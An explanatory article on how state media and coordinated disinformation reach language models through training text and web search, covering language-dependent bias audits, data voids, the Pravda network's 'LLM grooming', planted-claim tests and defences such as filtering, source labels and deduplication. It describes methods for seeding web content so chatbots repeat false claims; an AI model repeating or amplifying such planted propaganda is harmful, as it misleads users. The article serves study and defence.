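The judges in these studies decided which answer was more positive, not which was more accurate. Two answers can differ in tone and both be accurate if they mention different facts. Many of the questions, such as whether Xi Jinping is a great leader, have no verifiable answer. When a model calls China an autocracy in one language and a democracy in another, the language clearly affects its answer, but the comparison does not show which answer is right.

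A smaller test in the article's supplement used questions with official answers. Waight and colleagues asked three models at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. They asked in the main languages of 59 countries, without naming a country. When the national schedule differed from the American one, the models gave the American age 51 to 69 percent of the time. In these cases, GPT-4o gave the national age about 8 percent of the time for a country that is home to 60 percent of its language's speakers, and about 17 percent of the time for a country that is home to 98 percent.

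Here the influence of official text would help a parent who wants to follow local advice. Governments publish accurate information as well as propaganda, and both can reach a model the same way.

### Newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but the team has since repeated Studies 2, 4 and 6 on models current when the article appeared in May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messing (2026), a co-author of the article, reports that every model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

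The new results leave out questions that a model refused to answer, but the original study included them. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 percent. DeepSeek's results therefore cover a more selective set of questions than GPT-5.5's.

The newer models also completed many more of the state's phrases from memory. *Memorization Evidence* describes changes in the test that may explain some of the increase. The researchers now count a match anywhere in the reply, and they let the newer models write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. They also told the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it.

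The team did not repeat the pretraining experiment on these models, so the new results show that the pattern persists but add no evidence about its cause. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. Another likely cause in its case is that the Chinese government regulates its developer directly and can influence the model without going through the media.

### How much web text comes from state media

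In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured the share of training text that comes from state media in many languages. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of training text. They define state media broadly, including editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as government-controlled outlets. The table shows how much the share varies between languages.

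| Language | Percentage of pages from state media | Percentage of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Māori | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 |

State media makes up a large share of the text in languages with little else online, whether or not the government controls the outlets. In Chinese, Li and colleagues found a share of only 0.2 percent, far below the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found. But Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, and most of the matching text in CulturaX was on other sites.

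In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all English pages. Their output more than doubled in 2016, but the jump in their share after mid-2024 came mainly from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web text. Models now have much less independent public broadcasting to learn from than they did in 2013.

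A small overall share can still matter on a particular topic. In a case study of Russia and Ukraine, Li and colleagues analysed 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from state-controlled Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 percent of the claims from the two groups. A model also learns about Crimea from other countries' news media, which this comparison leaves out.

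### When a model retrieves state media

State media can also influence a model that was not trained on it, if the model retrieves it when answering a question. Li and colleagues tested this by asking four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in English and in the claimants' languages. Unlike the language audits, this experiment can show that state media changes answers, because the researchers controlled which documents the models received.

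Retrieving articles from a country's state media shifted the models' answers towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest with English-language articles, which mostly target foreign readers. Giving the models articles from all claimants made their answers more consistent across languages, which suggests that models weigh competing claims better when given more than one side.

Li and colleagues also report that state media made answers less factual, but they measured this by agreement with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered agreement in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. Wikipedia had an advantage because the answers were scored against it. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may handle conflicting information differently.

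### Influence without a plan to influence models

These effects can occur even when a government isn't trying to influence language models. The Chinese state wrote most of its scripts for newspaper readers, years before chatbots became popular. State outlets also tend to be free to read, while many commercial publishers charge readers or keep their articles out of training data. Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found was indirect and unintentional, but warn that it gives governments a reason to influence models deliberately.

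LLM grooming is the practice of publishing large amounts of material so that language models will learn or retrieve it. Researchers suspect the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, of doing this. Neither the amount of state media in training data nor a slant in a model's answers can establish that anyone intended to influence models, because ordinary propaganda for human readers could produce both. Shutting down every grooming campaign would therefore leave the influence of ordinary state media in place.

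## How often search-connected chatbots repeat coordinated falsehoods

An article can influence a chatbot through training only after a developer has collected it and trained a new model on it. Web search is much faster and can bring a claim into a chatbot's answers within hours.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes an October 2026 case in which a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that has often posted fake whistleblower videos. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. The pages that AI Overview cited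 did not mention the matter.

Researchers audit chatbots by asking several of them a set of questions and classifying the answers. The reported rates of repeating coordinated falsehoods range from about 5 to about 70 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted.

### How a claim gets from a website into an answer

A chatbot with search turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine ranks the matching pages, and software adds text from some of the top ones to the prompt. The model writes an answer from that text and from what it learned in training. For a false claim to reach the answer through search, the search engine has to find a page that contains it and rank that page high enough for the claim to be added to the prompt. The claim also has to get past any checking the model does.

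FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out that state media has the same advantage in search as in training data, because it is free to read while premium newspapers usually are not. A search can therefore return the propaganda without the reporting that contradicts it.

A page about one false claim may also match a question about that claim better than a careful article on the wider subject. Chatbots may also be more likely to cite recent pages. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes a study by the marketing firm Ahrefs of more than 1,000 blog posts that ChatGPT cited when asked for recommendations. Nearly 80 percent had changed within the year. That figure alone does not show this tendency, because most of the posts available on those topics may have been recent.

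Publishing copies on many sites gives a claim more chances. Suppose each page has a 5 percent chance of being one that the model reads. If twenty copies each had an independent chance, the probability that at least one would get through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. The real gain is probably smaller, because search engines filter out some duplicates and pages from one network tend to rank well or badly together.

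When several copies get through, they can look like corroboration. *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary group Wagner, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. It has claimed that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Chatbots cited the foundation's content through 437 links on a group of sites that reinforced one another. Together, these links are no better evidence than a single report, because they are what Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, calls "one source made to look like many".

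A model can avoid this mistake if it checks where each report came from. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit organisation, asked two models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 passed on the Russian defence ministry's claim, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it could find no independent verification. Mistral Large answered at least once that Russia had taken the village, with no caveat. Claude noticed that several documents had a single origin, which the models tested by Schuster and colleagues mostly failed to do.

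### Data voids

A data void is a topic with little reliable coverage, so a search returns mostly what interested parties have published. Researchers first used the term for search engines. The false claim that Russia took the village of Volnoye is a typical example. Mainstream outlets had not covered it because there was no capture to report. Journalists rarely write about events that didn't happen, so an invented event usually starts out in a data void.

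*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes three situations in which data voids arise. One is breaking news, when a claim circulates before anybody has had time to check it. Another is an obsolete term revived in a modern setting. The third is an unfamiliar phrase for an existing idea, where a search may miss the good pages because they use the usual name. BGR cites Google's statement that about 15 percent of all searches in 2025 had never been made before, although many were presumably new wordings of familiar questions.

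Chatbots can still give misinformation after journalists have filled a void in breaking news by publishing their findings. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about the claims. The search may have missed the correction, or the model may have received it and not used it.

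A campaign can also build a story around names that few other pages mention. Lawfare describes false claims that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy used stolen Western aid to buy a hotel and casino in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht. A search for one of these properties and Zelenskyy's name is likely to return mainly the invented story. When NewsGuard tested ten leading models on these claims, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

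### LLM grooming and the Pravda network

The same false answer can involve both LLM grooming and a data void, because the first term describes someone's intention to influence language models and the second describes a condition of the web.

The Pravda network, which shares only a name with the Soviet newspaper, is the example that researchers discuss most. According to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project on Russian disinformation, the network was exposed in February 2024 by Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, which called it Portal Kombat. The network republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources on many websites rather than writing its own stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

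Estimates of the network's size vary with the date and method. The Daily Declaration (2025) reports at least 150 domains in at least 46 languages, and cites a study that put the output at more than 10,000 articles a day, or over 3.6 million a year. The researchers thought the true figure was probably higher because their sample left out some of the most active sites. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) gives a later count of about 182 domains across 74 countries.

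NewsGuard believes that the network targets chatbots rather than human readers, but volume alone cannot establish that. Leaked documents give more direct evidence of intent, though they concern a different organisation, the Russia-based Social Design Agency. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes a strategy in these documents of creating tens of thousands of clone websites, partly because their content was expected to shape language models' answers. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* also draws on leaked documents, in which the stated goal is to "create an alternative information ecosystem" that determines what information AI systems will later have about the war.

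At least one Russian organisation has planned to influence language models, but that doesn't show that such plans work. Contractors who depend on a propaganda budget have a reason to promise results, and Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence.

### What the audits found

The Pravda network became widely known through a NewsGuard audit in March 2025. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. People still cite that figure, but developers have since replaced or changed the chatbots tested.

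Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own audit, putting 13 questions to each of four chatbots four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim.

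Later audits have looked at other campaigns, languages and outcomes. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) counted citations of Russian state-attributed sources in answers about the war in Ukraine. Hovhannisyan and colleagues at the Armenian news outlet CivilNet tested chatbots on claims that circulated before Armenia's 2026 election. In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined answers about the 2026 Latvian election.

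*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, PNAS, December 2026) is the largest audit. It used software to generate questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and others from ordinary news reports about Ukraine. The audit collected nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions from five models, or about three answers per model to each question.

| Audit | Chatbots or models | Questions and languages | What the researchers counted | Result |
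|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | Answers repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 4 | 13 questions, 416 answers, in English | Answers supporting the claim; answers citing Pravda sites | 5%; 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 | 300 questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
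| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 5 | 50 false claims, 3,000 answers, in English, French and German | Answers serving the operation; answers with no warning about the source | 16.6%; 30.9% |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues, September 2026 | 4 | 7 false narratives, 504 answers, in Armenian, Russian and English | Propaganda in answers to neutral questions, leading questions and requests to argue the case | 7.2%; 4.2%; 53.3% |
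| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | Contested or false claims in data voids, 128 answers per model | Answers repeating the claim | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 4 | Election questions, 18,263 answers, in Russian, English and Latvian | Answers citing sources that hostile states own or influence | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 5 | 6,000 questions about Ukraine, nearly 90,000 answers | Answers that align with Kremlin narratives | Under 10% |

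Subtracting these percentages from 100 would not show how often the chatbots rejected false claims, because a chatbot can also decline to answer, or discuss a claim without accepting or rejecting it.

### Hard questions and ordinary ones

GDI's 70 percent and Greene and Shapiro's figure of under 10 percent can both be right. GDI asked only about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Greene and Shapiro asked about a much wider range of topics, and they report in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) that alignment was even rarer on the questions drawn from ordinary news.

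Suppose a chatbot repeats falsehoods in 30 percent of its answers on data voids and 1 percent of its answers on everything else. An audit consisting only of voids would find a rate of 30 percent. An audit in which a tenth of the questions concerned voids would find 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 1, or 3.9 percent. The first audit measures how the chatbot performs on the hardest cases, while the second comes closer to what an ordinary user would see. However, even Greene and Shapiro's questions are not a sample of what people ask, and a low average does not make the chatbot more reliable for someone who asks about a false rumour.

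The wording of a question also affects how chatbots answer. In ISD's audit, chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in response to almost a quarter of the questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views, compared with just over 10 percent of neutral ones. Hovhannisyan and colleagues found a far larger difference when they told chatbots to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue for a false narrative. The chatbots produced propaganda 53.3 percent of the time. This figure reflects how often chatbots write propaganda on request more than what they treat as true, so it doesn't belong in their error rate for people looking for information.

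In the Armenian audit, chatbots repeated less propaganda in response to leading questions, which contained a false premise, than to neutral ones. Hovhannisyan and colleagues suggest that models recognise an openly false premise more easily. Their data support this only weakly, because 11 of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions concerned a single narrative, that world-famous artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. On the other six narratives, the chatbots answered one of about 144 neutral questions wrongly.

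That narrative came from fake videos of rock musicians, which CivilNet had debunked months earlier. When asked whether internationally known artists had criticised Pashinyan, the chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers, and some named people who did not appear in the original fakes. The fact-checkers found no such criticism by the people named. It is unusually hard to answer this question with a confident "no", because one genuine remark by any well-known artist would make the answer "yes", and there is no published list of artists who haven't criticised him.

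### Repeating, citing and endorsing

GDI's headline figure combines answers that present a claim as true, answers that flag or contradict it, and answers that only attribute it to a source. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers. It flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of those and presented it as true in 28 percent, or about 20 percent of all its answers. Mistral repeated the claim about as often, in 71 percent of its answers, but flagged or contradicted it in only 20 percent of those and presented it as true in 48 percent, or about 34 percent of all its answers.

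An answer that attributes a claim to the Russian defence ministry without comment is literally accurate, but it may mislead a reader who does not know that nobody else has confirmed the claim. Claude's answer on Volnoye included the fact that nobody else had confirmed the claim, but it still counts among the 70 percent.

The Demos audit used different categories. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6 percent of answers served the operation, either by endorsing its claims or by presenting them uncritically as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and about 52 percent rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Combining the first two groups into a 47.5 percent failure rate would treat a missing warning as equal to spreading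 the falsehood.

Citation counts can overstate how often chatbots repeat false claims. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers cited a Pravda site, but only four used it to support the false claim. The Latvian audit likewise found that answers were generally factual even though many cited hostile-state sources. Its figure of 34.6 percent for Russian therefore measures how often users encounter such sources, not how often they get false answers.

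Such citations can still do harm, because listing a propaganda site as a source lends it some respectability. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers with a Pravda link that did not support the claim. Only one of these answers explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as part of a set of "conflicting reports". In Latvia, the assistants rarely identified sources as state-affiliated.

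Citations can also understate how much a chatbot relies on a source. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without producing links, so it had to infer the sources from the text of Claude's answers. Claude read more state-aligned and sanctioned sites than Mistral did, but drew its answers from fewer of them. The two models' ranking would therefore reverse depending on whether an audit counted the sites they read or the sites their answers drew on.

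### The language of the question

In the Latvian audit, assistants cited hostile-state sources in 34.6 percent of their Russian answers, more than eight times the rate in Latvian. The Russian rate was 20.9 percent in a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, so Latvia alone does not explain the difference. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that retrieval itself is biased in Russian, and that Latvia's Russian-language media environment makes the problem worse.

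A search in Russian tends to find pages in Russian, a language in which state outlets publish a great deal. The language of the question therefore affects both what a model draws from its training data, as Waight and colleagues found for Chinese, and which pages it retrieves before answering. Two people who ask the same assistant about the same election, one in Russian and one in Latvian, may get answers based on quite different evidence.

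ISD's *Talking Points* seems to contradict this, reporting that the language of a question had only a limited effect. But ISD tested English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian state media publishes in those languages too, but it competes with much more independent journalism in them than in Russian. The topic of a question mattered more. Questions about peace talks produced twice as many citations of state-attributed sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees.

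Chatbots can also do worse in some languages even when propaganda isn't involved. In a separate audit of voting information for the 2026 US election, Greene, Shapiro and partners at the University of Pennsylvania found that every major commercial model performed much worse in Spanish than in English.

### Which model, and which version of it

No model does best on every measure. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. In the Armenian audit, which included the requests to write propaganda, Gemini had the highest rate of falsehoods, at 36 percent, and Claude the lowest, at 14.6 percent. Claude's rate was lower partly because it declined to answer more often, accounting for 18 of the 25 refusals.

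Many audits test free or cheap models. Hovhannisyan and colleagues chose free versions because the public can use them most easily. The Demos audit included GPT-4.1 Mini, and OpenAI objected that it had retired this model and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished the bare model in the audit from its finished product, which has built-in reasoning and checks the context. These objections are fair if an audit is meant to show what users of those companies' own chatbots see. But other businesses build services on the bare models, and their users may not get the extra checks.

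The same model can also give different answers to the same question. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, and the answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of the capture to presenting it as settled fact. Alyukov and colleagues found that repeated answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash differed 17 percent of the time on whether they supported a false claim, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the other chatbots. An audit that asks each question once can therefore catch or miss an error by chance.

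Performance does not always improve over time. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Chatbot Is Leaning More on Russian and Iranian Propaganda Sources*, asked Claude about pro-Kremlin falsehoods as typical users might. Claude repeated the false claims 15 percent of the time, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven NewsGuard audits over the previous year, it had cited such sources in only 4 percent of answers to similar questions. One audit does not establish a trend, but a change to a chatbot's search system could plausibly cause such an increase even if the amount of propaganda online stayed the same.

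### Is grooming or missing coverage to blame?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that most of these failures come from data voids. They reason that if grooming had worked, chatbots should cite Pravda sites in response to many kinds of question. Their audit contained three questions about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and ten about narrow claims, half of them taken from NewsGuard. All 34 references to Pravda sites appeared in the 320 answers about narrow claims, and none in the 96 answers about broad ones.

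They conclude that users are unlikely to see this material in normal use. Someone would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. They also warn that exaggerating the threat can reduce trust in reliable media and increase support for repressive policies.

Their result is good evidence that the Pravda network has not changed what models believe in general, but much weaker evidence against grooming through search. A network that publishes millions of articles on obscure subjects would likely succeed precisely where nobody else has written anything, which would produce the pattern Alyukov and colleagues found. They acknowledge that somebody can create a data void artificially. Their audit also used only three broad questions, so it could not rule out occasional successes on well-covered topics.

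A campaign can also prompt people to ask the specific question. The 850,000 people who viewed the fake video about Talarico had a reason to ask a chatbot about it when reliable coverage was scarce. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* studies such users, who come across a claim or phrase and then ask a short question about it. However, the Council on Foreign Relations says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots or simply benefited from them.

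The Demos researchers put more weight on deliberate manipulation. Of the foundation's web pages they audited, 98 percent allowed AI companies' programs to extract unlimited text. The articles also contained many statistics, invented chains of attribution, and few expressions of doubt. Miller argues that models mistake such features for signs of authority. A suitable method and precise numbers strongly influenced models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment, which makes this plausible, but the Demos audit does not test it. Chatbots may have cited the foundation because hardly anyone else writes about its claims. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare pages that make the same claim with and without these features.

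The Latvian results do not fit either explanation well. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of the hostile-state citations, and openly state-run media and institutions made up most of the rest. A campaign aimed at voters might have increased these citations before the election, but they did not increase. They were also most common on well-documented topics, which a data void cannot explain. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore mainly blame the way assistants choose sources.

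Different failures probably have different causes. Missing coverage helps explain why chatbots endorse invented events, such as the capture of Volnoye. It is a poor explanation for the many citations of Russian state media in Russian answers about well-covered subjects, which seem to come from how assistants search for and rank sources. Deliberate seeding certainly happens, but no audit has measured how much it adds to the effect of ordinary propaganda.

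### Tests with planted claims

An audit of existing propaganda cannot show what a chatbot would have answered if the propaganda had never appeared. Planting a new, harmless falsehood avoids this problem, because any chatbot that repeats it must have got it from the planted material.

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating it as fact, but Claude was not. One page was enough, without a network of sites, on a subject that nobody else had written about (a data void). The test does not show that a single page could overturn an answer on which many reliable sources agree.

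*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) reports a more systematic test of AI agents that rank options for a user. The researchers exposed models to a concept they had invented, sometimes with a fabricated search result to support it. They also asked the models directly whether the concept was real, in 50 trials for each model and subject area. Without the search result, most models called it fake in 62 to 95 percent of trials. GPT-5.4 was unsure in another 21 percent.

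The fabricated search result made most models more likely to identify the concept as fake, perhaps because it added details that gave more grounds for doubt. It made a few less likely to do so, including Grok 4.1 Fast, which then failed to identify the fake concept in 68 percent of cases. The concept influenced the rankings even of models that could usually identify it as fake.

Kanaan and colleagues found a similar gap with false notices, which models often acted on even after rating them untrustworthy. Asking a model whether something is real prompts it to look for signs of fabrication, but asking it to rank options does not. A chatbot answering from search results is in much the same position as the ranking agent, because its user has asked about the subject, not whether the sources are genuine.

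## Ways to make models less dependent on repetition and appearance

Telling a model to ignore repetition or to be more sceptical has had mixed results. Developers can also change the text a model learns from, fine-tune the model afterwards, or control which documents it receives when it answers. Most of these defences have a drawback, usually the loss of some true information along with the false.

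### Filtering the training text

TildeOpen is a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to keep Russian propaganda out of the model's training text. They first removed websites on public and custom blocklists, including sites that European regulators have banned for spreading propaganda. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material, so they automatically sorted it into 200 clusters by topic and deleted those whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. Deleting these clusters removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

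A blocklist alone would probably have missed a lot, because text from state media spreads to many other websites, as Waight and colleagues found for Chinese-language text. But a topic filter can't distinguish propaganda from an article that refutes it, so it would also delete an independent Russian journalist's reporting on the war. The model then has less to draw on when somebody asks in Russian about the war, and may depend more on web search, which often returns state sources in Russian.

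The team tested the finished model on grammar, reading comprehension, science, general knowledge and national exams. None of these tests shows whether the filter changed what the model says about the war. The best way to find out would be to train a second model without the filter, but training TildeOpen took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

Bergmanis and colleagues also removed repeated text. In most languages, they counted a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had appeared elsewhere. This limits how often the same wording appears in the training data, but it would do little against the varied documents that Slocum and colleagues used to make models believe false claims.

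### Attaching source names to the text

Developers can tell the model where each document came from instead of deleting doubtful text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of pretraining. They calculated the loss only on the document itself, so the model could use the name to predict the text but was not trained to predict the name. They left the names out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them.

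A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 percent with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. On TruthfulQA, adding source names raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, but training the ordinary model on the extra text raised it to 37.8. Source names may therefore have made the model better in general rather than more resistant to popular errors. Each result also comes from a single training run.

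Naming a website in the prompt also changed the model's answers. It scored 60.9 percent on a test of common sense when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, and 53.6 percent when it began with 4chan's. Invented addresses could also raise the score, which shows that the model was responding to a credibility cue. Source names make such cues easier for a model to learn, whether or not they are a good guide to truth.

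Attaching source names can also make a model dependent on them. A model trained with them throughout scored 28.8 percent on difficult science questions when the prompt had no web address, compared with 42.7 percent for an ordinary model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with such labels are worse at inferring the type of text from a short prompt, but catch up when the prompt is longer. In news text, *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about a document's origin, and most of that benefit probably came from the web address.

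These labels identify the publisher of a claim, not its origin. If forty newspapers print the same government script, the model receives it under forty different names.

### Training a model to ignore repeats

Schuster and colleagues found that printing a table twice could make a model prefer its answer, even over a more credible source. Their fine-tuning method uses two versions of the same model. The teacher stays unchanged. The student starts out identical, but training can adjust a small set of added parameters. Both receive a prompt with two conflicting tables, and the student also receives a version in which one table appears twice. Training reduces

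loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repeat, student without repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repeat, student with repeat)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives the first answer probability p and the student gives it q, then

D = p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

The first term of the loss keeps the student's source preferences close to the teacher's when nothing is repeated. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice. Suppose the teacher gives a government agency's answer a probability of 60 percent. The student does the same when nothing is repeated, but gives it only 30 percent when the rival table appears twice. The first term is then zero and D in the second is about 0.28, so the loss is 0.8 × 0.28, or 0.22. The loss would be zero if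 the student still gave 60 percent when the rival table appeared twice.

Schuster and colleagues applied this to Gemma-3-4B, using 1,500 prompts with newspapers and private individuals as sources. They then trained briefly on the first term alone to restore more of the original preferences. The whole process took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They tested the model on other facts, with government agencies and social media users as sources, and added a prompt telling it to assess the sources' credibility.

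Before training, the model favoured a government table over an unsourced one by 29.6 points. Repeating the unsourced table shifted the result by 45.9 points, enough to reverse the preference. After training and with the new prompt, repetition shifted the result by only 9.55 points, 79.2 percent less. The model still favoured the government table by 21.5 points without repetition, 72.5 percent of its original preference, and by about 12 points with it. Against a social media user's table, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

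These figures combine the effects of the training and the prompt. They also come from one small model choosing between two answers, with exact copies as the only form of repetition. Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the method works in more realistic settings. A model trained to disregard repeats may also disregard independent corroboration, which often looks similar.

Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to refuse 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones. The models then took fewer harmful actions in response to real scams and hoaxes, but the reduction was smaller when the models did not first rate each notice's credibility. The training also made them less able to complete legitimate requests, by an amount that varied between the models.

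### Removing copies before the model reads them

Software can also remove duplicates from the search results. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, first measured how common copies are in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. They counted two articles as near-copies if at least about 60 percent of their combined five-word sequences appeared in both. By this measure, 18.9 percent of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most were wire stories, syndicated articles or articles shared between papers with the same owner. Of 150 sampled matches, 27 were errors caused by standard text such as login notices.

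They then asked models whether claims about invented people were true. Phi4 accepted 21 percent of the false claims after one report and 90 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. A note explaining that all three were reprints of one wire story made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It accepted 64 percent of false claims after a single report without a note, but none after three copies with one. It also stopped accepting true claims, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than counting the copies as one report.

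If the copies are removed, the model doesn't need to discount them. But comparing five-word sequences caught none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test based on the names, numbers, dates and quotations in each article. The software treated a later article as a copy if fewer than 40 percent of these details were new. The idea is that a reporter who covers an event independently will usually find another witness or figure.

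To test the whole system, they inserted claims into real news articles and gave the model only the earliest report in each group of copies. The table gives the percentage of claims that two models accepted.

| How the claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, copies removed | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, reprinted | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, rewritten | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
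| False, rewritten with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from two sources that colluded | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

The result for reprints overstates how well removing copies works, because the researchers used the same software to find the reprints and to remove them. The results for rewritten articles don't have this problem. Removing copies also lowered Llama 3.2's score on true claims by ten points, apparently because the model had relied on repetition to accept those too. And it can't help when a model accepts a false claim after a single report, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with 93 percent of false claims.

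The software recognised only 17 percent of articles that shared a source, such as a press release, with another outlet's article. Journalists usually add names and figures of their own, which makes the article look independent. A system has to trace where the information came from to catch these cases. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a model trace each cited source to the interview, experiment or dataset behind it, and group sources that share one. Tracing the origin may not be enough, though. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could recognise that two reports described the same medical trial and still count the second as independent corroboration.

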